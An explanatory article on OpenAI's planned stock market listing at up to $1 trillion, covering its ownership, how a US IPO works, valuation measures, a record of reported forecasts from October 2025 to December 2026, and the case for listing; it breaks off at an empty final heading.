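# OpenAI's planned stock market listing at up to $1 trillion

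## OpenAI and how a company goes public

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is preparing to sell its shares to the public for the first time. This first sale is called an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, and afterwards the shares trade on a stock exchange. Reuters reported in October 2025, in *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation*, that the offering could value the company at up to $1 trillion. In early discussions, OpenAI had looked at raising at least $60 billion.

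The listing has not happened yet. OpenAI sent a draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in June 2026. Two rivals then went public first. They were SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). EconoTimes names no source for that date, but *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same one and credits the Financial Times. Meanwhile, OpenAI is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This is above the $1 trillion Reuters reported for the listing but below the $1.4 trillion or more that OpenAI sought from private investors in September, as both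 EconoTimes and Faisal report. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the first part of that round in November.

### OpenAI and its owners

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI that would benefit everyone. Training large AI models turned out to cost far more than donors were likely to give, and within a few years the nonprofit had a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control, and its task was to put safe development ahead of profit. Microsoft became one of the largest backers and had invested $13 billion by October 2025.

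That month OpenAI reorganized again, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The law requires directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the corporation.

Reuters reported that the Foundation held 26% of the company at that date and Microsoft about 27%. The remainder, a little under half, belonged to employees and other investors such as SoftBank, Thrive Capital and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the company reaches certain milestones. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, so these percentages are probably no longer exact.

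The Foundation controls the for-profit company through special governance rights, as described in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic's Move Toward Public Markets* (2026). Its 26% stake alone would not let it outvote the other owners. Selling more shares therefore reduces the Foundation's portion of the profits but does not automatically weaken its control.

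Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Few investors would want shares in a company that a court might order to become a nonprofit again. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed it too late. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) lists the verdict, along with the reorganization, among the events that cleared the way for a listing.

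### From choosing banks to the end of the lock-up

A US listing usually takes a company several months from the first draft of its prospectus, and longer if it pauses on the way.

A company going public starts by preparing its accounts and choosing its banks. A company of OpenAI's size needs three years of audited income statements, prepared to the SEC's standard for public companies. In April 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Associated Press that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue. The company also picks investment banks as underwriters, which help to write the prospectus, find buyers and set the price. In most large offerings, the banks buy the shares themselves and resell them at once. Their fee is often around 7% of the money raised in a mid-sized offering and nearer 1% in the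 very largest, which would be $600 million on an offering of $60 billion.

Next, the company confidentially sends the SEC a draft of form S-1, the document that contains the prospectus. The draft needs no signatures from directors and no filing fee. The company can revise it, leave it for a year or withdraw it without revealing its finances to rivals. OpenAI chose to announce its own filing on 8 June 2026 in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), explaining that it expected the news to leak. It said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The notice is only a few sentences long, partly because OpenAI issued it under the SEC's Rule 135, which allows a company to announce a planned offering in bare outline as long as it does not start selling.

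OpenAI has since used this freedom. In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Three weeks later, Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview summarized in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Neither statement required OpenAI to take any action with the SEC, and the draft can stay on hold until the company wants to proceed.

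While the draft is confidential, SEC staff read it and reply with written comments, usually after about four weeks. They might ask how the company counts a certain kind of revenue, or why it has left out a risk. The company answers and amends the draft, often over several rounds. The SEC checks whether investors will get the information the law requires, not whether the business is sound or the price fair. The letters become public only after the offering.

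The company then publishes the prospectus, which SEC policy requires at least 15 days before the roadshow begins, along with the earlier confidential drafts. For the first time, anyone can read its audited accounts, the risks it faces, what it pays executives and who its largest shareholders are. The company is liable to investors for false or misleading statements in the prospectus, which makes it a much more reliable source than an interview or a leak. OpenAI has not reached this stage, so outsiders must work out its revenue and losses from press reports and what the company chooses to disclose.

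The roadshow is a sales tour, today held largely by video, in which executives present the company to pension funds, asset managers and other large investors. It typically lasts one or two weeks. By then the company has published a price range, and the banks collect orders stating how many shares each investor wants and the highest price they would pay. Given the 15-day rule and the length of a roadshow, OpenAI would have to publish its prospectus by about the first week of June 2027 to start trading by the end of that month. Under long-standing SEC rules on the age of accounts, any listing after mid-February 2027 would also need audited figures for the whole of 2026.

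On the last evening of the roadshow, the company and its banks set one price and divide the shares among the investors who ordered them. SpaceX, unusually, named its price at the outset, filing in early June 2026 to sell around 556 million shares at $135 each, or about $75 billion in total, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential S-1 Filing* (2026). The banks normally also hold an option to buy extra shares at the offer price, up to 15% of the offering. Traders call this a greenshoe, after the first company to use one. If the price falls in the first weeks, the banks support it by buying shares in the market. If the price holds up, they buy the extra shares from the company, which raises more money for it. In Anthropic's offering, EconoTimes reported, the option covered 147 million shares and the banks used all of it.

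Trading opens the next morning with an auction on the exchange. The opening price can be well above or below the offer price, but the company's proceeds stay the same. If investors pay $60 billion for shares at $100 each and the shares open at $110, those investors gain $6 billion on paper, and the company might reasonably conclude that it sold too cheaply. An opening price of $90 would instead leave them with a paper loss of $6 billion.

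Employees and early investors usually cannot sell on the first day of trading because they have signed a lock-up, a promise to the banks to hold their shares for a set time, most often 180 days. The lock-up is a contract that the law does not require, so its terms vary, and many companies release shares in stages. It matters most when the company has sold only a small share of its stock. If 6% of the shares trade freely and insiders hold the other 94%, insiders can sell a small fraction of their holdings when the lock-up ends and still put more shares on the market than were trading before.

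### What a valuation measures

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The money it raises in an IPO is far smaller than its valuation.

A hypothetical company with 9.4 billion shares sells 600 million new ones to the public at $100 each, raising $60 billion before fees. It now has 10 billion shares, worth $1 trillion at that price. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised. The new shareholders own 600 million of the 10 billion shares, or 6% of the company. The pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash, is $940 billion, or 9.4 billion shares at $100 each.

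If the company and its investors had agreed on $1 trillion as the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation would be $1.06 trillion and the same $60 billion would buy 5.7% of the company rather than 6%. The difference is small because the sum raised is small relative to the valuation. It was larger in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年* (2026) that OpenAI raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion, and if the whole sum went into new shares, the investors received about 14.3% of the company. Mistaking $852 billion for the pre-money valuation would give 12.5%.

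The same arithmetic shows how much a large round can dilute existing owners. A shareholder who held 26% before the March round and bought nothing in it would have ended up with about 22%, and one who held 27% with about 23%. The present stakes of the Foundation and Microsoft may differ from these figures, since either may have bought or received shares in the meantime.

A third figure, the fully diluted valuation, also counts shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. Suppose the invented company owes its employees 500 million shares as pay and has given them options, which are rights to buy another 500 million shares at $40 each. Counting every promised share brings the total to 11 billion shares and the valuation to $1.1 trillion. Many analysts adjust this figure because option holders must pay for their shares. Their $20 billion would let the company buy back 200 million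 shares at the market price of $100, so the options would add only 300 million.

| Measure | Shares counted | Valuation at $100 a share | Stake bought for $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money | 9.4 billion | $940 billion | – |
| Post-money | 10 billion | $1 trillion | 6.0% |
| Fully diluted, after the correction for options | 10.8 billion | $1.08 trillion | 5.6% |
| Fully diluted, every promised share | 11 billion | $1.1 trillion | 5.5% |

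All four valuations describe the same company on the same day at the same share price. Newspapers could fairly print any of them, and seldom specify which in their headlines. For OpenAI, it is also unclear whether to count the shares from the Foundation's warrant, because the warrant yields them only if the company reaches its milestones, and whether it will is a guess.

The example also assumes that the company sells only new shares. Existing owners may sell some of their shares in the same offering, and they receive the money from those sales. If half of the $60 billion came from such sales, the company would receive $30 billion, although the public would still own $60 billion of shares.

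Once trading starts, the price of the shares that change hands sets the value of all the rest. In the invented company, a one-dollar fall in the share price cuts the valuation by $10 billion, but no cash leaves the company's accounts. Real offerings have been similar. Faisal reports that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so the price of the roughly 7% of shares sold to the public set the value of the rest.

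Private valuations call for even more caution. In a private round, the company negotiates a single price with a handful of investors, and nobody can test it by selling the next morning. The investors also tend to get better terms than the public. They commonly buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. Some contracts also grant them extra shares if the company later lists at a lower price. Such a clause could matter to OpenAI, because a $1 trillion listing would value it a fifth below the $1.25 trillion of its latest private round. If any of its investors have such a clause, OpenAI would have to disclose it in the public prospectus.

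## What was reported and what followed, October 2025 to December 2026

The press began writing about an OpenAI listing in the last week of October 2025, as soon as the company had finished its reorganization. On 28 October, Altman said in a livestream that going public was "the most likely path for us", given how much capital the company would need, but he gave no date. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing unnamed people, that an offering could take place as early as 2027. Kotova, summarizing the Journal's story in *OpenAI could have one of the largest IPOs in history in 2027*, wrote that those people called the talks preliminary and thought OpenAI might list later or not at all.

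### The Reuters report of 29 October 2025

The $1 trillion figure, a filing in the second half of 2026 and Friar's target of 2027 all come from one exclusive that Reuters published on 29 October. Its sources were three unnamed people "familiar with the matter".

Reuters credits all three sources with the valuation of up to $1 trillion, but only "some of the people" with the statement that OpenAI was considering a filing as soon as the second half of 2026. Reuters got Friar's date second-hand, from sources who said she had told some associates that the company was aiming for a 2027 listing. "Some advisers" predicted an earlier listing, around late 2026. Reuters did not specify what kind of advisers these were.

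The sources also warned that the talks were at an early stage and that the figures and timing could change with the growth of the business and the state of the markets. Many later retellings dropped these caveats. The $1 trillion was an upper limit, and since private investors had valued OpenAI at $500 billion that month, reaching it would mean doubling the company's value before or at its listing. The $60 billion that OpenAI had looked at raising was a minimum, and the sources thought a larger sum likely. Even that minimum would have been about twice the record at the time, the roughly $29 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in its 2019 offering.

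OpenAI's spokesperson replied that an IPO was "not our focus" and that the company "could not possibly have set a date". This narrow denial leaves open whether OpenAI was preparing to list and whether anyone had discussed $1 trillion. The day before, Altman had called a listing likely. The reply does not contradict the three sources, because they had described the timing as unsettled.

A third account, Muppidi's *Why OpenAI Is Likely to Tap Private Investors Again*, appeared the same week on the technology news site The Information. Citing a person who had taken part in the discussions, Muppidi reported that a listing might not happen until 2027 at the earliest. The reasons included the size of the offering and the time regulators would need to review it. Muppidi also predicted that OpenAI would raise more private money first, which it did in March 2026 with the $122 billion round.

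In October 2025, most of the people who spoke to reporters expected OpenAI to list in 2027. Only unidentified advisers expected it to list sooner.

### The reports of a fourth-quarter listing

In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of the year, the date its advisers had given, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. The market for new listings was reopening after a slow period, and bankers were speculating that 2026 could be a blockbuster year. The Journal cautioned that listing by the end of the year would be difficult for a company growing so fast and facing so much competition. OpenAI also still faced a lawsuit from Musk, who was seeking up to $134 billion in damages.

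The Journal also reported that OpenAI's executives worried privately that Anthropic would list first. Anthropic had told its financial partners that it was open to listing by the end of the year. On 30 January, Fortune (2026) discussed the report that OpenAI might bring its listing forward to 2026. It expected the proceeds to come on top of the private round then under way.

Reuters repeated the $1 trillion figure on 20 February 2026 in Babu and Rooprai's *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*. The article cites one unnamed source for OpenAI's spending target on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run its models. It mentions the valuation in half a sentence of background, in almost the same words as in October and without citing a source for it. The new source may have confirmed the figure, but nothing in the article indicates that.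 The February report therefore probably relies on the same three people as the October one, rather than adding new evidence.

In October, a $1 trillion listing would have doubled OpenAI's valuation. By February, the company was negotiating a private funding round at a valuation of about $830 billion, so a $1 trillion listing would have given the new investors a gain of about 20%.

In March, CNBC reported that OpenAI could list by the fourth quarter. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*, CNBC relied on one unnamed source and noted that the timing could change. No executive publicly confirmed the date. In April, Friar told the Associated Press that she wanted the company "to be ready" but declined to give a timeline, ABC News reported.

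On 28 April, Rolfes (2026) argued in *OpenAI*, a research note for the financial data company PitchBook, that the realistic window for the listing had moved from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027, largely because of the company's huge spending obligations. The first press report that OpenAI itself was leaning towards a later listing came almost two months afterwards.

### From the filing to a 2027 date

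OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step. OpenAI said the listing "may be a while", but that having filed gave it "the option to go public sooner".

Two days later The Information published parts of a Slack message in which Altman told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*, 2026). Altman added that many things could make it "sooner or later in that range", and that a delay could become more attractive if AI systems looked likely to start building better AI systems quickly. A spokesperson declined to comment on the report. This is better evidence than most earlier reports because The Information was quoting a written message from the chief executive, not someone's memory of a conversation. Many investors then believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing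 to list as fast as they could, but Altman's message suggested less urgency.

On 25 June The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward moving the offering from 2026 to 2027. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) later summarized the Times report, which gave the performance of SpaceX's newly listed shares as a leading consideration. Quartz (2026) wrote the day after the Times report that OpenAI's advisers had urged caution. This was something of a reversal, because the advisers in the October report had expected a listing sooner than Friar did, though outsiders can't tell whether they were the same people.

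In October 2025, $1 trillion had been the most that OpenAI might be worth. By June 2026, it was apparently the valuation Altman wanted before taking the company public. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, described him as holding out for that figure, which was only about 17% above the $852 billion valuation in the March round.

Friar gave staff a firmer date at an all-hands meeting on 19 August, telling them that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), which cites a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. A 2026 listing remained possible if "our business continues to inflect", meaning if growth kept speeding up. Friar also told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". OpenAI did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked about the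 remarks.

In an interview on 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked Altman whether 2026 was ruled out in favour of 2027. He replied, "I would say not 2026", and gave the state of AI safety as the reason. Ma published the exchange the following day. Every earlier date had come from unnamed people, leaked remarks or outside analysts. Altman was speaking on the record, although his wording was tentative and he did not promise a listing in 2027.

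In the autumn, OpenAI went back to private investors. On 25 October, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that sources described the new round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, so OpenAI evidently still planned to list. On 4 November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, that he believed the company would be ready for a listing in 2027, and he answered yes when asked whether it could go public that year. This was a weaker claim than Friar's "will be". *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026), which reported his remarks, also noted that the company wanted extra cash in case the 2027 listing slipped.

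The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027, and no newer date had emerged by 5 December. Faisal writes that the paper spoke to six people familiar with the private fundraising, and that two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved. Friar had already named 2027 in August and Altman had ruled out 2026 in September, so OpenAI had only narrowed its target to half of that year. EconoTimes nevertheless presented the new date as a delay from 2026.

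These details may be unreliable because they come from second-hand accounts of the Financial Times article. Landymore (2026), summarizing the same article in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, put the proceeds of Anthropic's listing at $81 billion, whereas Faisal put them at more than $100 billion.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Date | Forecast | Who made it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
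|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Valuation of up to $1 trillion | Three unnamed people, in Reuters | Untested; private round at $1.25 trillion |
| October 2025 | Filing as soon as the second half of 2026 | Some of the same people | Confidential filing on 8 June, three weeks earlier |
| October 2025 | Listing in 2027 | Friar, as the same people relayed it | Still the plan |
| October 2025 | Listing around late 2026 | Unidentified advisers, in Reuters | Wrong |
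| October 2025 | More private money before a listing | Muppidi | Right |
| Early 2026 | Listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Unnamed sources of the Journal and CNBC | Wrong |
| April 2026 | Listing in mid- to late 2027 | Rolfes | Open |
| June 2026 | Listing within a year | Altman, to staff | Open until June 2027 |
| September 2026 | No listing in 2026 | Altman, on the record | Right |
| December 2026 | Listing in the first half of 2027 | The Financial Times, via Faisal | Open |

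Friar's date of 2027 has held up best over thirteen months in which OpenAI raised a record private round, won a lawsuit and filed with the SEC, and two rivals went public. It is not yet confirmed, because OpenAI still has not listed. It was also easier to get right than the advisers' date, since it covered a whole year and theirs only a few months. As chief financial officer, Friar helps set the timetable, so what she told associates was as much a plan as a prediction.

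Forecasts that OpenAI would list in late 2026 were wrong, although the timetable was possible. Anthropic disclosed its filing on 1 June and began trading in November. OpenAI announced its filing a week after Anthropic and, at the same pace, could have listed before the end of the year. Its executives chose not to, for reasons that included market conditions and safety. A forecaster in January could have correctly estimated how long a listing would take and still got the date wrong, because the decision depended on later events, such as the fall in SpaceX's shares in June.

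OpenAI's own plan in the first months of 2026 is harder to determine. Faisal writes that the company had initially expected to list that year, but the earliest report has Friar aiming for 2027. The company may have sped up its plan in January and slowed down again in June, using the June filing to keep both dates available. Or Friar may never have changed course, and other people inside or outside the company may have been pushing the earlier date. Friar's refusal to give a timeline in April is consistent with both explanations. Headlines about OpenAI "delaying" its IPO to 2027 omit that 2027 was the first date anyone attributed to its finance chief.

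The forecast about the filing was nearly right, but Reuters did not specify whether its sources meant a confidential draft or the public prospectus. If they meant the draft, OpenAI filed slightly earlier than they forecast. The earliest date they gave was wrong if they meant the prospectus, though they had said only that OpenAI was considering filing then.

Nobody can check the $1 trillion forecast until the shares trade. Private investors have since agreed to a higher valuation, so the forecast looks less bold than it did in 2025. But the two investors who spoke to the Financial Times thought the company might list below that valuation.

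### What unnamed sources can know, and what they may gain

Most of this record comes from anonymous sources, which is normal for a large offering. US securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares before it has published a prospectus, and a careless remark by an executive can force the company to postpone the sale, so company officials tend to keep quiet. But bankers, lawyers, accountants, directors and large shareholders all learn something of the plan. So do some prospective buyers, because SEC rules allow a company to sound out big institutional investors in private, even before it files.

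Sources like these can know about the company's current plans. A banker at a planning meeting knows which quarter the company is working toward, and an employee can read Altman's Slack message. They can also know that someone has proposed a $1 trillion valuation, but not what the shares will sell for, since that depends on orders from investors who have not yet seen the accounts. Banks competing for a role in an offering also have a reason to show the company a flattering number, and an early figure may be only the top of one bank's range. Reuters did not report how its sources arrived at their figure.

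Three sources are also not always independent evidence. If they all attended the same meeting or saw the same presentation, they can confirm that the discussion took place, but their agreement doesn't make the estimate more likely to be accurate. A reporter may know whether this was the case, but readers of the October article can't check.

The possible motives for a leak depend on the source. Underwriters earn their fee only if the offering happens, so a banker might want an early date reported. Existing shareholders benefit if a high listing price makes their shares easier to sell or borrow against. For the company, a leak can be an easy way to test a price, hurry private investors who fear that the next round will cost more, or reassure employees who hold shares they cannot freely sell. None of the reports on OpenAI's listing shows which of these motives, if any, led to the leaks.

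There is clear evidence that people who might talk to the press had money at stake in the timing of the listing. When the press reported in June 2026 that OpenAI might wait until 2027, the news hurt SoftBank and the banks. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers and is publicly traded, so a rumour about when OpenAI will list can change SoftBank's market value within hours.

It also mattered which company listed first. Lise Buyer, founder of the IPO advisory firm Class V Group, said in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that the company that lists first "gets to define 'the playing field'", meaning the measures of success and the companies that investors use for comparison. The second company must accept these or explain why it deserves different ones. Someone who wanted OpenAI to beat Anthropic could therefore have gained from reports of an imminent OpenAI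 listing, which might have persuaded investors to save their money for it.

Some sources had interests in both companies. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor with shares in both told the Financial Times, in a remark quoted by Landymore. Such an investor is well placed to compare the two companies, but might also want a lower price in OpenAI's unfinished private round or a higher price for the Anthropic shares they already own.

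Named speakers also have motives. Friar was addressing employees whose pay depends partly on the shares, and Altman ruled out 2026 while OpenAI was asking private investors for another $30 billion. But both will have to explain themselves if 2027 ends without a listing, whereas nobody has had to answer for the prediction of a listing in late 2026.

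## The case for listing: why AI developers turned to public markets in 2026

Altman's main reason for taking OpenAI public is "the capital needs that we'll have", as he put it in an October 2025 livestream (Edwards, *ChatGPT maker reportedly eyes $1 trillion IPO despite major quarterly losses*, 2025). He repeated the point that December, saying "We need lots of capital" (Fortune, 2025). Friar's best-known remarks are about timing and readiness, so they add little to the case for listing.

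A prospectus has to be more specific, because the company must state under "use of proceeds" what it will do with investors' money. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, lists "the expansion of our AI compute infrastructure" first among the uses in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ahead of rockets and satellites. SpaceX could still spend the money differently, since the same passage gives management "significant flexibility" over it. When Anthropic announced its draft in June, it gave no reason for listing and said only that the filing "gives us the option to go public". Its later prospectus revealed how much compute it had agreed to buy.

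### Paying for compute years ahead

An AI developer needs compute to train a model and more compute to run it each time someone uses it, which is called inference. An ordinary software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing, but an AI developer's costs rise as people use its models more. OpenAI's inference costs grew fourfold in 2025, according to a report that Babu and Rooprai cite.

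Data centres take a year or more to build, and their owners usually want a long contract before they borrow the money. An AI developer therefore has to commit before it knows what it will earn. OpenAI has agreed to pay the cloud company Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, according to Capacity's *OpenAI's IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history* (2026). One year of that contract would cost more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Capacity also lists $38 billion over seven years for Amazon's cloud and $22.4 billion through 2029 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

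Ordering too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its filing also showed $895.4 billion of compute commitments, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

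Anthropic's total compute bill seems to have grown very quickly. In late September, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put it at $518 billion. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimated roughly $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion for future leases. These figures probably cover different sets of contracts, so part of the apparent growth may reflect differences in what was counted.

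Some commitments are easier to leave than others. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use its data centres, or about $45 billion over three years. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*, so Anthropic could end its commitment for less than $4 billion.

All three companies have large compute bills, but some needed cash more urgently than others. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and AI accounted for $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Two more quarters like that would have used up the rest. SpaceX also owed $20 billion on a bridge loan due in September 2027. Companies usually repay such short-term loans from a later fundraising. SpaceX did not list repayment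 among its uses of the IPO proceeds, but "general corporate purposes" could cover it.

Anthropic was in a much more comfortable position. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Hobart (2026) found this surprising in *Understanding Anthropic*, because a business that needs so much capital would normally list while making big losses. Anthropic's revenue had outgrown its spending for a while, so it listed to pay future bills. The offering and an accompanying private share sale raised about $118 billion, or 13% of its compute commitments. Customers, lenders and later share sales will have to provide most of the rest.

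### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and $600 billion

Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). In February 2026, Reuters reported a spending target of about $600 billion through 2030, and *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the company was giving investors the same figure. These figures suggest that OpenAI had cut its planned spending by more than half.

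The $600 billion and $1.4 trillion figures probably cover different periods. The $600 billion runs to 2030, whereas Altman wrote in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion covered about eight years, which would run to 2033. Spread evenly, the larger sum comes to $175 billion a year, or $875 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI would more likely spend less in the early years, because the data centres do not exist yet. So $600 billion by 2030 could be consistent with the original plan if OpenAI spent $800 billion in the following three years.

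The two figures may also include different costs. Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 gigawatts gives about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to common estimates for building a data centre and filling it with chips. Companies such as Oracle pay much of that cost at first and recover it from OpenAI over many years, whereas "compute spend" more naturally means what OpenAI itself pays in a given period. Capacity's article contradicts itself, describing the $600 billion first as excluding the contracts OpenAI has already signed and later as a contractual obligation. Reuters' phrase "total compute spend" counts against the first description.

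OpenAI may still have scaled back. In April 2026 it paused a British data centre project because of energy costs and regulation, and Microsoft later moved to take over a site in Norway after OpenAI failed to agree terms. As of early December, the February figure appeared to be the latest total.

Which number is right matters little to the case for listing, since the $60 billion that OpenAI considered raising in 2025 would cover only a tenth of the smaller one. Capacity puts the extra capital OpenAI needs through 2030 at $207 billion but cites no source. HSBC published the same figure in November 2025, before OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March round, so the remaining gap may be smaller.

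### Bigger cheques and cheaper loans

Few private investors can put in tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. The announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists 18 "significant investors".

A listing opens a company to many more buyers. US rules keep most ordinary savers out of private share sales and limit mutual funds to holding 15% of their assets in investments that are hard to sell. Index funds, which copy a list of leading shares, must buy a large company's stock once it joins the list. A listed company can also raise more money when it needs it, often within days. Google's parent company, public since 2004, was planning in June 2026 to raise another $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

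One defensible argument for listing is that public markets can repeatedly supply sums as large as OpenAI's private round in March, while a private company has to persuade the same few dozen investors each time. Capacity exaggerates when it calls public markets "the only pool of capital deep enough" for OpenAI, because the March round was slightly larger than everything Anthropic raised in November, although Amazon reportedly made part of its contribution conditional on events such as a listing.

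OpenAI will also have to borrow. It needs hundreds of billions of dollars, and "much of it is going to have to come in the form of debt", Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said in Axios' *OpenAI's future IPO frenzy* (2025). Selling shares on the stock market makes borrowing easier and should lower the interest rate. Lenders are repaid before shareholders, so money from shareholders protects lenders against losses. Lenders can also read a listed company's audited accounts every year and watch its share price for early signs of trouble.

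Listing might let AI developers borrow at lower interest rates. While still private, Anthropic agreed to pay 9% interest on $42 billion of notes from the chipmaker Broadcom, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic adds the interest to the debt rather than paying it in cash, and at that rate a debt doubles in about eight years. On the full amount, a 6% rate would save almost $1.3 billion in the first year. But nobody knows how much of the 9% rate is due to Anthropic being private and how much is due to it being a young company with enormous bills. Private companies can also get large loans, as SpaceX did when it borrowed $20 billion before listing.

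### Shares as money for acquisitions and staff

A company can also use listed shares to buy other companies. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI's Next Move?* noted that the people who spoke to Reuters in October 2025 gave this as a reason for OpenAI to list, alongside easier fundraising. If OpenAI offered a start-up's owners $5 billion in listed shares, the owners could look up the price and sell as soon as any lock-up ended, whereas with private shares they would have to take OpenAI's word for the value and might wait years to sell.

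Being able to pay for acquisitions with listed shares is probably a minor motive, since private companies already buy other firms with stock. OpenAI bought the software firm Statsig in 2025 for about $1.1 billion in its own shares. SpaceX bought xAI entirely in stock while both were private, although Musk controlled both companies, so they had little need for a market price to reach agreement.

Employees and early investors also want to be able to sell their shares. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, and venture capital funds have to return cash to their own investors after about ten years. A private company can arrange occasional sales to outside buyers, but it decides when they happen and how much each person may sell. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem. It held a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion after the 2025 reorganization and pledged $25 billion to charitable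 work, but it can't easily pay for grants with shares that aren't publicly traded.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed for sales by existing shareholders, but they sold only 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares in the offering, or about 2%, according to the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026). They received roughly $2 billion, and the company received $91.6 billion. This is good evidence that the offering was mainly for the company's benefit. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion, common among critics of large listings, that insiders mainly want to cash out, because heavy selling on the first day would have alarmed buyers, and insiders can sell once their lock-ups expire.

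Altman gave another reason in December 2025, when he said OpenAI would "cross all of the shareholder limits" at some point. Under US law, a company with more than $10 million in assets must start publishing its accounts once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors. Shares that employees receive as pay are mostly exempt. Such a company can stay unlisted, but it then bears much of the burden of being public without being able to sell shares on an exchange. An older, stricter version of the rule helped push Google to list in 2004 and Facebook in 2012.

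In the same interview Altman called it "cool that public markets get to participate in value creation". OpenAI's size weakens this argument about fairness. Facebook was worth about $104 billion when it listed, so people who bought then shared in most of its later growth. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, private investors would already have made the gains up to almost ten times Facebook's value at listing. Altman acknowledged part of this, saying OpenAI would be "very late to go public" compared with earlier companies.

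### The race to list first

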